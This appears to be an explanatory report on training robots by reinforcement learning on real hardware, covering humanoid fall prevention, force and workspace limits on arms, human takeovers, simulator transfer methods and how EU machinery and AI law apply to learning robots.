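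Long and colleagues tried to stop five movements on a real G1, 30 times each, near the most difficult moment. There were 5 failures in 90 attempts on the three easiest movements and 28 in 30 on the hardest. For the second-hardest, the paper reports 1 failure in 30 in one place and a failure rate of 50% in another. They did not record the robot's pose in these trials, so they inferred the falls from the output of the two networks they were testing. Errors in the networks could also have affected the count.

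The robot tries to stop only if both networks have predicted for five control steps in a row that it can. Otherwise, it switches to damping mode and goes down. In a simulated test of 16,161 stops, always trying to stay upright would have caused 797 falls. The rule allowed only 31 of those failed stops, but it also blocked 1,491 that would have succeeded. With the rule, the robot would go down 2,288 times, almost three times as often as without it.

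This is worthwhile only if a deliberate fall does much less damage than a failed stop. In simulations by Meng and colleagues, damping mode reduced peak contact force by only about 22% compared with leaving the walking policy on, while their landing policy reduced it by 68.3%. Long and colleagues designed their system so that such a landing policy could replace damping mode. A humanoid that learns on hardware would probably need one.

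## Robot arms that learned on hardware

An arm on a fixed base cannot fall over, so a stop button can usually end a bad movement. The danger comes from contact. The arm can press too hard, break the object it is handling, strain its joints against something that won't move, or hit a person who reaches in to reset the task.

### Limiting force and reach

Engineers can remove much of this danger before the robot tries anything. For tasks that involve contact, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, let the policy set a target for the gripper ten times a second. A compliant controller, which gives way when the arm meets resistance, pulls the arm towards that target and updates its force 1,000 times a second. Apart from two correction terms, the force is that of a spring and a damper:

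F = k · e + d · ė

Here e is the distance between the gripper and its target, ė is the rate at which that distance changes, k is the stiffness and d is the damping. Suppose k is 1,000 newtons per metre and an untrained policy puts the target 10 cm below a table top. The arm would press on the table with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10 kg object. A softer spring would press less hard but make the arm less accurate. Luo and colleagues keep the spring stiff and cap e at a maximum Δ. If Δ is 1 cm, the spring can't push with more than 10 newtons, however bad the command is. The robot still learns that pushing into the table brings no reward, but it doesn't damage the table or the arm.

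The cap is weaker against sudden movements. Luo and colleagues derive a bound of kΔ + 2dΔf, where f is the control frequency. The second term covers the worst case, in which the error jumps from one limit to the other between two control steps. With d at 50 newton-seconds per metre and f at 1,000 per second, this term is 1,000 newtons. It might come into play in a violent reversal, though never in a steady push. The bound covers only the force that the controller commands, and a moving arm can hit something harder than that because of its momentum.

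A bounded workspace limits what the arm can hit. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an arm to insert a USB plug. From its starting position, the gripper could move 3 cm to any side, 16 cm down and 1 cm up, and could turn by about half a degree. These limits enclose about 0.6 litres, so even random commands could not move the gripper to the operator's face or a camera stand. However, the USB port has to be inside this space, so only the force limit protects it.

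Walking robots can't use either limit in this form, because their legs have to support their whole weight and their task is to leave the starting area.

### From ball-in-a-cup to human takeovers

In the late 2000s, Jens Kober and Jan Peters taught an arm to swing a ball on a string into a cup. A person first guided the arm through the movement. The copied movement missed the cup, but policy search adjusted it until the arm caught the ball regularly, within about 100 trials. PILCO, an algorithm that Marc Deisenroth and Carl Rasmussen introduced in 2011, reduced the number of trials in another way, by learning a model of the physics from a few trials and improving the policy inside that model. A real cart learned to swing up a pole after less than 20 seconds of movement, and a low-cost arm later learned to stack blocks.

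Both methods relied on compact measurements such as the position of a ball or block. The PR2 of 2015 worked from camera images, but a planner supplied its labels. Luo and colleagues trained arms from camera images and rewards, with a person ready to take over. Their system is called HIL-SERL, for human-in-the-loop sample-efficient robotic reinforcement learning. Training an arm to insert a memory card into a computer's motherboard goes as follows:

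1. An operator steers the arm by remote control and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes about five minutes. A network learns from these to recognise success, and its verdict becomes the reward: 1 for a finished insertion and 0 for anything else.
2. The operator records 20 demonstrations, which go into a store of human data.
3. The robot attempts the task for up to ten seconds. The operator watches with a hand on a 3D mouse and can take over at any moment, steer the arm out of trouble and hand back control.
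4. The computer saves the operator's actions in both the human store and a general store. It saves the policy's own actions only in the general store.
5. Meanwhile, a learning program draws half of each batch from each store, updates a Q function and the policy, and sends the new policy to the robot.
6. The arm returns to a slightly different starting position and tries again. The operator steps in less often as the policy improves.

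Training on the memory card task took 1.5 hours, including pauses and resets. In that time the robot made about 32,000 decisions, equivalent to 53 minutes of movement. The table compares the finished policies with policies that only copied people. For the first four tasks, the copying policies had as many demonstrations as the finished policies and a similar amount of correction.

| Task | Training time | Success from copying | Success with HIL-SERL |
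|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% |
| Pick up and insert a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% |
| Fit a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% |
| Whip a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 100 trials, so by the rule of three a perfect score is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%. Luo and colleagues state that training did not damage the delicate motherboard parts, and the computer started up after the robot assembled it. They do not report the number of collisions.

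### What a takeover adds to the reward

When a ten-second attempt ends with a reward of 0, the learner can't tell which of its 100 actions went wrong. When an operator takes over, the learner can see roughly when the trouble began and what to do about it. Like the teacher in DAgger, the operator supplies correct actions for situations the learner caused, but the operator can do so before the arm jams the card.

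By taking over, the operator therefore both protects the robot and labels its data. The more often the operator has to step in, the more supervised the learning becomes. In the experiments, the share of time under human control fell to zero by the end of training. The extra supervision ended too, and the policy had to work without the operator's protection before training was considered complete.

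The corrections made a large difference on tasks that need precision. When Luo and colleagues removed them and increased the demonstrations from 20 to 200, success fell to 48% on the memory card task and to zero on the dashboard panel task. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot never succeeded.

HIL-SERL trains its Q function on what followed from the operator's action, then shifts the policy towards actions with a high Q. A correction isn't strictly a label, because nothing in the update pulls the policy directly towards the operator's action. Human data still count for more, because the learner samples them more often. Suppose it draws equally from a human store of 3,000 steps and a general store of 30,000. A corrected step is in both stores, so the learner draws it 11 times as often as one of the policy's own steps. If the operator's movement was clumsy, the learner can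 still find a better one. The finished policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 seconds for policies trained to copy human actions.

Takeovers can also distort what the robot learns. If the operator takes over whenever a memory card tilts and completes the insertion, the stored data will show tilted cards leading to success, and the Q function may overrate the actions that tilted them. Luo and colleagues therefore advise against repeatedly making long corrections that finish the task, especially early in training. They found that the policy improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. An operator concerned only with protecting the hardware would take over sooner and for longer.

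A person also has to be fast enough to correct the robot. The Jenga movement lasts two seconds at most, so Luo and colleagues considered corrections impractical for it. They also used none for flipping an object in a pan. In both tasks the policy commanded forces directly, so the cap on position error did not apply either. The two most dynamic tasks therefore had the least protection, which was acceptable with a wooden block and a pan but would not be with a knife.

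Several later systems keep the operator and make more use of the corrections. According to *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026), ConRFT combines copying with Q-learning, and HAPO uses the operator's takeovers to steer a large pretrained model away from unsatisfactory motions. *ReF-HIL* (2026) again starts with 20 demonstrations and a 3D mouse, and shapes the Q function around actions close to the operator's.

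### Replacing the operator with geometric rules

Watching a robot for hours is tiring and expensive. Liu and colleagues replaced the operator's corrections with rules based on a single demonstration. Their method, AutoSERL, has three:

- If the gripper is more than 2 cm from the nearest point on a moving section of the demonstrated path, a motion planner brings it back to within 5 mm. The rule ignores points that would take the gripper backwards.
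- If the gripper is near the target object and has made less than 5 mm of progress along the path in 20 steps, the computer assumes that it is stuck. The arm backs off to a safe point and replays the demonstrated approach.
- Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the computer switches off both other rules for good.

The computer stores these automatic corrections the same way HIL-SERL stores human ones, so they also act as extra supervision. They are poorer labels, though, because they show what happened in the demonstration, not how to recover from the robot's particular mistake.

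Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks, including inserting plugs, hanging up a spoon and pulling open a drawer with a hook. It succeeded in all 50 trials of each task after 8 to 45 minutes of training. An earlier version of HIL-SERL, which had 20 demonstrations and no takeovers, managed between 0 and 20 successes after the same training time. HIL-SERL needed 6 to 70 minutes and was faster than AutoSERL on only one task. AutoSERL also learned to work faster than the demonstration, completing one plug insertion in 54 steps instead of 99.

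Experiments with parts of the method removed show that a safeguard can hinder learning. Without the rule for stuck grippers, the robot learned more slowly than with no safeguards, because the path rule pulled it into positions close to failure and left it there. When the rules stayed on throughout the drawer task, performance peaked and then declined. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to the policy's reliance on the corrections, a weakness shared by the simulated policies trained with a safety filter.

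The rules also check only position. A gripper jammed against a socket can press on it for 20 steps before the computer reacts, so the method still depends on compliant control. A person still has to judge whether each attempt succeeded. Because the rules describe only one path, Liu and colleagues expect them to fail on tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

### Large pretrained policies

Since about 2025, training for many robot arms has started from a vision-language-action model, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motor commands. Developers train these models on demonstrations from many tasks and robots. After some further demonstrations, the models can attempt a new task, but they are often unreliable, so researchers then let them practise.

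In *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a policy with several billion parameters on robots that folded laundry, assembled cardboard boxes and made espresso. People labelled each attempt a success or failure, and experts took over during some attempts. A second network learned to predict how many steps remained until success. From its predictions, the computer calculated whether each action had gone better than expected and marked it "positive" or "negative". The policy then learned by ordinary supervised training to produce each recorded action given its mark. At run time, it always receives the mark "positive".

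This refines return-conditioned policies, which could favor a worse action because of lucky outcomes. In the earlier example, pushing right always gave a return of 11, while pushing left gave 20 a quarter of the time and otherwise nothing. A robot that pushes each way equally often has an expected return of 8. All pushes to the right and a quarter of those to the left exceed that and are marked positive, so 80% of the positive pushes are to the right. A policy that reproduces them averages 9.8, while one conditioned on a return of 20 always pushes left and averages 5.

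Amin and colleagues always mark an expert's corrections as positive, whatever the second network predicts, so a takeover serves as a label. They add that even experts are inconsistent when they interrupt a moving robot, and that corrections do little for finer qualities such as speed, which the robots had to improve through their own attempts.

For box assembly, the robots made 600 attempts on their own and 360 with takeovers, then did the same again with the improved policy. If every attempt had used the full ten minutes allowed in testing, the two rounds would have taken 320 robot-hours. Boxes per hour fell after the first round but reached twice the original rate after the second. The final policy folded and labelled boxes with about 90% success. For T-shirts and shorts, the robots made 300 attempts per round without takeovers. The success rate rose above 90% in the first round, and output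 rose by 50% over two rounds. On the espresso task and the most varied laundry, practice roughly halved the failure rate. The main results count a dropped coffee holder or a spilled drink only as a failed attempt, so they don't show how often the robots broke or spilled anything.

Other groups freeze the large model and train a small network to correct its commands. In Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, the correction starts at zero and can't exceed a set size. The robot uses it only if

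Q(s, corrected action) − Q(s, original action) > δ

where δ is a threshold. Otherwise it follows the frozen model. Their system, FIND, also avoids most manual resets by choosing tasks that undo one another, such as opening and closing a drawer. A vision-language model looks at the table, works out which tasks are possible and compares photographs from before and after each attempt to decide whether it succeeded.

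FIND gives each possible task a weight equal to its recent failure rate, with a small minimum. If the robot can choose between a task it completes 90% of the time and one it completes 40% of the time, the weights are 0.1 and 0.6, so it practises the second task six times in seven. This is a good use of robot time, but it produces more failures per hour than splitting the time evenly would.

Su, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Pretraining to Proficiency*, restrict practice further. In their method, PARTS, a correction to the frozen model is active only during the few steps at which the model usually fails. People identify those steps and choose which movements the correction may change. For picking up LEGO bricks, it can change only how far the gripper opens. AI coding agents write the programs that switch the corrections on, judge the results and reset the scene, and people review the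 programs' decisions.

| System and task | Practice | Before | After | Human help during practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues: eight table-top tasks | 456 attempts in 6 hours (one of five runs) | 55% | 71.9% | 30 scene repairs |
| Su and colleagues: move a cable between routers | 29 minutes | 50% | 95% | none for steering or rewards |
| Su and colleagues: sort LEGO bricks | 17 minutes | 54% of bricks | 82% of bricks | none for steering or rewards |
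| Su and colleagues: put earbuds in a case | not stated separately | 10% | 40% | some resets, checks of the rewards |

Su and colleagues summarise the results of the last two tasks as a rise in full-task success from 32% to 61%. Those figures match the average of the LEGO score, which gives credit for each brick, and the earbud success rate, which rose from 10% to 40%. Each test had 20 trials, so the earbud result rose from 2 successes to 8, which could be partly luck. The cable result, which rose from 10 successes to 19, is much less likely to be due to luck.

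### Whether a good starting policy makes exploration harmless

Systems like these suggest that exploration on robot arms is no longer very dangerous. The robot begins with movements that often work and tries small variations on them. Amin and colleagues describe their exploration as largely greedy, since it relies on the model's natural variation and on human takeovers to find anything new. A LEGO correction that changes only the gripper can drop or squeeze a brick, but it can't swing the arm into the operator. People had to repair the scene 30 times for Fang and colleagues, and none of the recorded causes was breakage. In 21 cases an object had dropped in an awkward position, in 7 the robot couldn't separate objects, and in 2 an object was out of reach.

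The argument is convincing about exploration, but it doesn't account for failures of the starting policy. When FIND rejects a correction, it falls back on a model that fails 45% of the time. SOOPER's fallback policy has to stay within a safety budget, whereas FIND's only has to look more likely to succeed than the correction. The robot that pierced a cardboard box with its blade was also following a frozen policy.

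Tests outside training show that pretrained models can behave very badly in unfamiliar scenes. In *VLA-Stem* (2026), a real arm that had learned from 50 demonstrations per task collided in 73% to 100% of trials with fixed or moving obstacles. A separate safety policy, trained in simulation, reduced this to between 20% and 40%. *RedVLA* (2026) describes a robot that tried to open a drawer while another open drawer blocked it. The robot stayed almost still and kept pushing with more than 100 newtons. The scene was designed to cause trouble and appears to be simulated, but a robot that practises without resets will also create awkward scenes. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, most repairs followed failures that had moved objects into positions the training data covered poorly.

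Further learning can also damage a good starting policy. Su and colleagues tested a rival method, EXPO-FT, that keeps updating the large model. On the cable task, the starting policy succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, but after EXPO-FT training it succeeded in only 4 of 20. The training also sometimes disrupted the unplugging step, which had been reliable. The comparison left out the human takeovers that EXPO-FT normally uses, and with 20 trials the drop could be partly due to chance. Still, the result is a reason to freeze the original model, as FIND and PARTS do.

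A good starting policy also doesn't make the robot gentle, and neither does a reward for success alone. A robot that scrapes a plug into a socket earns the same reward of 1 as one that slides it in cleanly. *OopsieVerse* (2026) adds a measure of damage to simulated household tasks. After a policy trained on demonstrations practised moving a cup of water with a penalty for damage, its rate of safe success rose from 20% to 100%. A simulator can calculate damage exactly, but a real robot would have to infer it from force sensors and cameras.

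The force limit is therefore the protection that depends least on what the robot has learned. It matters for people as well as parts, because Luo and colleagues pulled objects out of the grippers and forced the grippers open by hand while testing their finished policies. It is hard to estimate how often damage still occurs, because the studies of HIL-SERL, AutoSERL, FIND and PARTS count successes, corrections or resets, but not damage. Even if none of the 456 attempts in FIND's six-hour run caused damage, the rule of three would allow a rate as high as one damaging attempt in about 150, or one every two hours at that pace.

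## Training practice outside the experiments: simulators, guards and rules

Companies that sell walking robots can train a policy in a simulator, where falls damage nothing, and copy only the finished policy to the robot. Long, Zhao and colleagues point out in *A Survey* (2025) that simulators avoid the high costs and risks of real-world experiments. The first run on a real robot then tests whether the policy works despite the simulator's errors.

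### One policy for thousands of simulated robots

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the humanoid maker Figure, describes how a walking controller was trained in this way. The simulator ran thousands of copies of the company's Figure 02 robot in parallel and produced years' worth of data in a few hours. The reward favoured movements that resembled human walking, with heel strikes and swinging arms. It also included terms for speed, power consumption and resistance to pushes.

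Each simulated robot had different physical properties, and a single policy had to control them all. Engineers call this domain randomisation. If ξ stands for the properties of one simulated robot and its floor, the search looks for the parameters θ that

maximise E_ξ[ J(θ; ξ) ]

which is the expected return averaged over every version of the physics that the engineers included. Suppose the grip of the floor varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.0, where grip is the largest sideways force a foot can exert as a fraction of the load on it. A gait that needs a grip of 0.6 slips on a third of these floors. A gentler gait that needs 0.35 works on all of them, so it can have the higher average return even if it is slower. It should also work on a real floor whose grip nobody has measured, provided that the grip is above 0.35.

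On the real robot, a controller corrects the joint torques about a thousand times a second to make up for errors in the simulated motors. Figure showed ten robots walking with the same network and no individual adjustments. The company does not report the number of falls, and it acknowledges that a policy trained in simulation is "guaranteed to work only on these simulated robots". Even this guarantee is too strong, because a policy that has controlled thousands of simulated robots may still fail on the next simulated robot.

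### What the simulator gets wrong

Friction is a common source of error in simulators. In *Probabilistically Safe Policy Transfer*, Held, McCarthy and colleagues (2017) moved a policy from a simulator to a real PR2 arm. The real arm seemed to have much more friction than the simulated one, and they had to increase every torque by 30% to get it moving properly.

Delays matter more for a robot that has to balance. A humanoid 1.3 metres tall, with its centre of mass halfway up, tips over roughly like a pole, and its lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.26 seconds. If the motors respond 40 milliseconds later than they did in the simulator, the lean grows by 17% before the correction begins, and a policy that learned to push just hard enough in the simulator will not push hard enough to recover.

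Contact with the ground is also hard to predict. A foot that comes down at half a metre per second onto a floor 1 cm higher than expected will land 20 milliseconds early. If the controller sends 50 commands a second, each command lasts 20 milliseconds, so the leg may spend a whole control step carrying out a command meant for a foot in the air.

Engineers can vary friction, delay and floor height in the simulator, but they have to anticipate each simulator error and choose a wide enough range for it. Averaging over the simulated variations can also hide danger. Suppose the safety budget is 25, and a policy has a safety cost of 10 on nine simulated floors and 100 on a tenth. The policy passes because its average cost is 19. If the real floor resembles the tenth one, the robot's cost will be about four times the budget.

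*SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports that policies trained with ordinary domain randomisation stayed within the safety limit in the simulator but exceeded it by a wide margin on two real machines, a remote-controlled race car and a four-legged Unitree Go1.

### Starting with weak motors

One response is to limit how hard the real robot can push until it has shown that it behaves safely. Held and colleagues measured p, the share of time steps in which the robot broke a safety limit. They assumed that the worst damage it could then do was proportional to its torque limit T, so the expected damage was at most p · T. To keep this below a chosen level D, they set the torque limit after each round of practice to

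T = D / (p + Δ₁ + Δ₂)

The two extra terms account for the next round possibly being less safe than the last. Δ₁ is the probability that the policy commanded more torque than the old limit allowed, because a higher limit would let those commands through. Δ₂ is the share of the policy's actions that one update could change. For the update size Held and colleagues used on the new robot, Δ₂ is about 0.13.

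Suppose D is 0.5, the robot breaks the limit 30% of the time (p = 0.3) and Δ₁ is 0.07. The sum is 0.5, so the torque limit is 1 newton-metre. If practice reduces p to 0.05 and Δ₁ to 0.02, the torque limit rises to 2.5. The torque limit could also rise by no more than 5% per round. In the simulated tests, going from the initial 0.1 newton-metres to the maximum of 3 would therefore take at least 70 rounds, or about an hour of movement.

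The task on the real PR2 was to swirl a cup full of almonds without spilling them. Over five repetitions of about eight minutes each, the arm spilled 7.8 almonds on average with the method and 18.2 with no torque limits. In the simulated tests, leaving out either Δ₁ or Δ₂ made the robot exceed its damage limit.

The method is meant to start with T below D, so that the expected damage is acceptable even if the robot breaks the limit at every step. On the real arm, a torque that low was too weak to overcome the friction. Held and colleagues therefore started with T at 1.8 newton-metres and D at 1.3, which is safe only if p is below 72%. All three training runs stayed within the damage limit, but the simulator's error had weakened the protection at the start, when the policy was least tested.

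Weak motors suit an arm, which can move slowly, but not a walking robot, whose legs have to carry its weight.

### Avoiding states where simulators disagree

SPiDR puts the caution into the simulated training instead, so that the policy is already careful on its first real run. It rests on a bound for the expected cost on the real robot:

C_real ≤ C_sim + (γL / (1 − γ)) · D

C_sim is the average cost in the simulators, and D is now the average distance between the next state a simulator predicts and the state the real robot would reach. L limits how quickly the expected future cost can change from one state to a nearby one, and γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.99 and L at 1, an average error of 0.1 per step could add 9.9 to the cost. The robot may therefore exceed its budget even if the policy always stayed within it in simulation.

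Nobody can measure D without running the real robot. As and colleagues estimate it from the disagreement between simulators. At each step of training, the computer gives the same state and action to several simulators with different physics and calculates v, the variance of their predictions. It then charges the policy

c + λv

where c is the ordinary safety cost and λ plays the same role as in SOOPER. Suppose λ is 100. On a straight road, simulated cars with different tyres might end up at positions with a standard deviation of 1 mm, which adds only 0.0001 to the cost. In a hard turn the standard deviation might be 5 cm, which adds 0.25. The policy learns to slow down before turns because the simulators can't agree on what would happen there.

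As and colleagues prove that the finished policy is safe on the real robot if the penalty, λv, is at least as large as the worst simulator's true error requires. They also show that the penalty can be large enough, given a suitable λ and a limit on how far the simulators are from reality. The engineer has to choose λ without knowing that distance. If every simulator leaves out the slack in a worn gear, their predictions will match and v will be zero. The penalty will then be zero too, even if the policy relies on a movement that the real gear can't make.

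On hardware, SPiDR kept both robots within their limits, with five trials per policy on the car and ten on the Go1. The car also received more reward than it did with ordinary domain randomisation, because it drove more slowly and so did not overshoot the target. The Go1 completed every trial without falling, whereas policies from RAMU, a competing method run with its default settings, followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. A policy that completes ten trials without a fall could still have a fall rate of up to 26%.

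The extra safety takes little computing time. As and colleagues varied the number of simulators per step in three simulated tasks and found that eight were enough, and training took only slightly longer than usual. Lost performance may be a bigger drawback, since the policy may avoid a safe manoeuvre because the simulators predict different outcomes for it.

### Practising inside a video model

Physics simulators need a description of every object in the scene, which is difficult to provide for a kitchen table full of groceries. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts the next frames of video from the current scene and the robot's commands. A vision-language-action model then practises inside the predicted video:

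1. The policy proposes 16 ways of doing the task, in blocks of eight commands.
2. The world model predicts the eight video frames that would follow each block.
3. One network estimates from the frames whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability that each command will make the robot touch an obstacle.
4. The computer makes successful attempts more probable and risky ones less probable, with a learned multiplier setting the price of risk.

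The researchers trained the video model on 1,500 simulated attempts for each group of tasks, and half of those attempts contained collisions. For the real robot, they added 50 demonstrations per task, none with a collision, so no real arm had to hit anything to supply training data.

They then tested the policy on five real tasks with Franka arms, including putting bread in a toaster and stacking blocks with two arms. A box stood in the way each time. The table gives averages over 50 trials per method.

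| Method | Training or protection | Task success | Success without touching the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | copies demonstrations | 20% | 10% |
| AEGIS | safety filter on the copied policy | 18% | 16% |
| SafeVLA | rewards with a safety limit, no world model | 40% | 36% |
| WoVR | world model, no safety limit | 66% | 22% |
| SafeDojo | world model with a safety limit | 76% | 70% |

Practising in a world model was not enough to make the robot careful. WoVR's policy succeeded in 33 trials but touched the box in 22 of them, while SafeDojo's succeeded in 38 and touched it in 3. SafeDojo's policy therefore succeeded without touching the box in 35 trials, compared with 18 for SafeVLA's, a gap too large to be due to chance. These figures do not include any contact in SafeDojo's 12 failed trials.

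The simulated tests also counted collisions in failed attempts. With obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo avoided all contact in 73% of attempts. AEGIS did so in 82%, but completed only 32% of tasks, compared with SafeDojo's 65%. When the researchers moved the obstacles to places not used in training, SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success shrank from about 8 percentage points to 0.1.

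The labels record only whether the robot touched an obstacle, so brushing against a box counts the same as hitting it hard. Errors in the predicted video can also build up from one block of commands to the next. The method makes practice harmless, but if the policy still touches obstacles, people need some other protection.

### Guards that work whatever the policy does

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), requires manufacturers to first design hazards out of a machine, then guard against those that remain, and only then rely on warnings and training. If a small, light robot can do the job, it is therefore preferable to a heavy one behind a fence.

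A fence protects people only while its gate is shut, so the Machinery Regulation requires a movable guard, such as this gate, to have an interlock that stops the machine when the guard opens and prevents it from starting until the guard closes. If a person could reach the danger before the machine has stopped, the gate must also stay locked until it is safe to enter. For example, if an arm takes half a second to stop, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 80 cm in that time. An interlock without a lock is therefore not enough if the arm can reach within 80 cm of the gate.

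This is especially important when training on hardware, because people repeatedly enter the enclosure to reset the task. The Minitaur that learned to walk in two hours needed more than a hundred manual resets. If the robot can reset itself, people have to enter less often.

Held and colleagues point out that training a robot in an enclosure without people doesn't prepare it to work among them, so its behaviour may be unexpected and dangerous when it leaves. Simulators carry a similar risk, since they too protect people only during training.

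An emergency stop depends on someone noticing the danger in time. An arm moving at 1 metre per second travels half a metre while a person takes half a second to react. The Machinery Regulation therefore treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards. It also requires that the stops create no additional risks. Cutting the power to an upright humanoid could drop it on someone, but the rules allow an emergency stop to trigger a protective movement, such as sitting down.

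Speed limits help because the energy of a collision grows with the square of the speed. Moving parts that weigh 10 kg carry 5 joules at 1 metre per second and about 0.3 joules at a quarter of that speed. Like the force limits used when training robot arms, a speed limit has to be enforced outside the policy, by a controller that learning cannot change.

A tether protects a walking robot from falls, much as a fixed base keeps an arm from toppling. If the rope is slack, it can jolt the robot when it catches it. For a 35 kg humanoid that drops 10 cm before the rope goes tight and then stops over another 5 cm, the average pull is about 1,030 newtons, or three times the robot's weight. A tight rope avoids this jolt but carries some of the robot's weight, and Hu and colleagues found with their small humanoid that the policy can come to rely on that support. A tether also doesn't stop a swinging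 arm from hitting the person holding the rope.

### What European law requires of a learning robot

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, Directive 2006/42/EC remains in force, and machines that manufacturers put on the market under it before that date can stay on sale. An official paper on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website gives the same date after an amendment in July 2026. The Regulation sets general requirements, and technical standards give engineers more detailed ways to meet them. ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots, has a new edition from 2025.

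Most of the training in the experiments on walking robots and arms would probably fall outside the Regulation, which exempts machines specially built for temporary research use in laboratories. This exemption might not cover a standard commercial arm that a university uses for research. But the manufacturer's duties concern machines that go on the market or into service, and going into service means the first use for the intended purpose. A company that trains a prototype in its own hall has usually not reached that stage, so the people there depend mainly on workplace safety law.

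Learning after the sale is different. The Regulation explicitly mentions a machine's "learning phase". The manufacturer has to set the limits of the safety functions in advance, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazardous situation. A machine with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that works with some autonomy has further requirements:

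- It must stay within its defined task and movement space.
- People must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the intended changes in its behaviour.

These rules allow a robot to keep learning if something outside the policy protects people. An arm in a locked cell could try new movements, because no change to its policy would let it reach a person. Compliance would be much harder for a humanoid exploring new gaits in a crowded shop, since one bad update could make it fall on a customer. The Regulation defines a hazard as a potential source of injury or damage to health, so if a robot in a locked cell breaks only its own leg, the damage mainly concerns its owner.

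The law is less clear about a policy that learned in a simulator and no longer changes, like Figure's. The Regulation's definitions don't include "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a company that certifies products, argues that the term covers models trained once and then frozen, because their behaviour is just as complex and unpredictable in use. On that reading, most machine-learning components in machinery would face the extra requirements. But a certifier has a commercial interest in a broad reading, and the Regulation's references to a learning phase and to the "intended evolution" of behaviour better fit a machine that changes after sale. Intertek is right about the practical danger, though, because a frozen policy can also fail on an unfamiliar floor.

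The Regulation lists safety components that use self-evolving machine learning among the products that need a special conformity assessment. The list also covers such systems when they are built into a machine and perform a safety function. A learned network that decides when to stop a humanoid would probably be covered if it counts as self-evolving. A policy that moves an arm would not be covered merely because it was learned, as long as conventional devices handle safety. Walking policies are harder to classify, because keeping a heavy robot upright is their task and also protects the people beside it.

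In July 2026, the European Union changed how these rules fit with its AI Act, the general law on artificial intelligence. Both laws would otherwise have applied directly to AI in machinery, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the official reason for the change, which was that this might cause overlaps. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), is reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It removes machinery from the products to which the AI Act's requirements apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

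The AI Act would not have regulated most training anyway. It exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as shown by the marked-up version of the law in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company can therefore train a robot in a closed hall without meeting the Act's requirements, but it may have to follow additional rules to test the robot in a public place.

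### Accident records

To tell whether learning robots injure people more often than programmed ones, investigators would need the number of accidents and hours of operation for each kind. The Machinery Regulation lists several European sources of accident data, including the European Injury Database and Eurostat's statistics on accidents at work. Member states must report data from these and other sources every five years, starting in July 2025.

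But the states report by category of machinery, and the only categories defined by machine learning are those for safety functions. An arm that moves by a learned policy and has an ordinary emergency stop has no category of its own. If it injured someone, the state would not have to report whether the arm was still learning, running a frozen policy or following a conventional program. Individual accident files may contain that information, but the reporting system doesn't include a comparison of the three cases.

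The number of training hours matters as much as the number of accidents. Even 1,000 hours of hardware training without an injury would, by the rule of three, be compatible with a rate as high as one injury every 333 hours. Better evidence may come from the requirements due in 2028, which have to reflect the AI Act's rules on monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents. Reports under those rules could cover accidents involving high-risk AI in machinery, but would leave out most of those that happen while a company is training a robot it has not yet sold.
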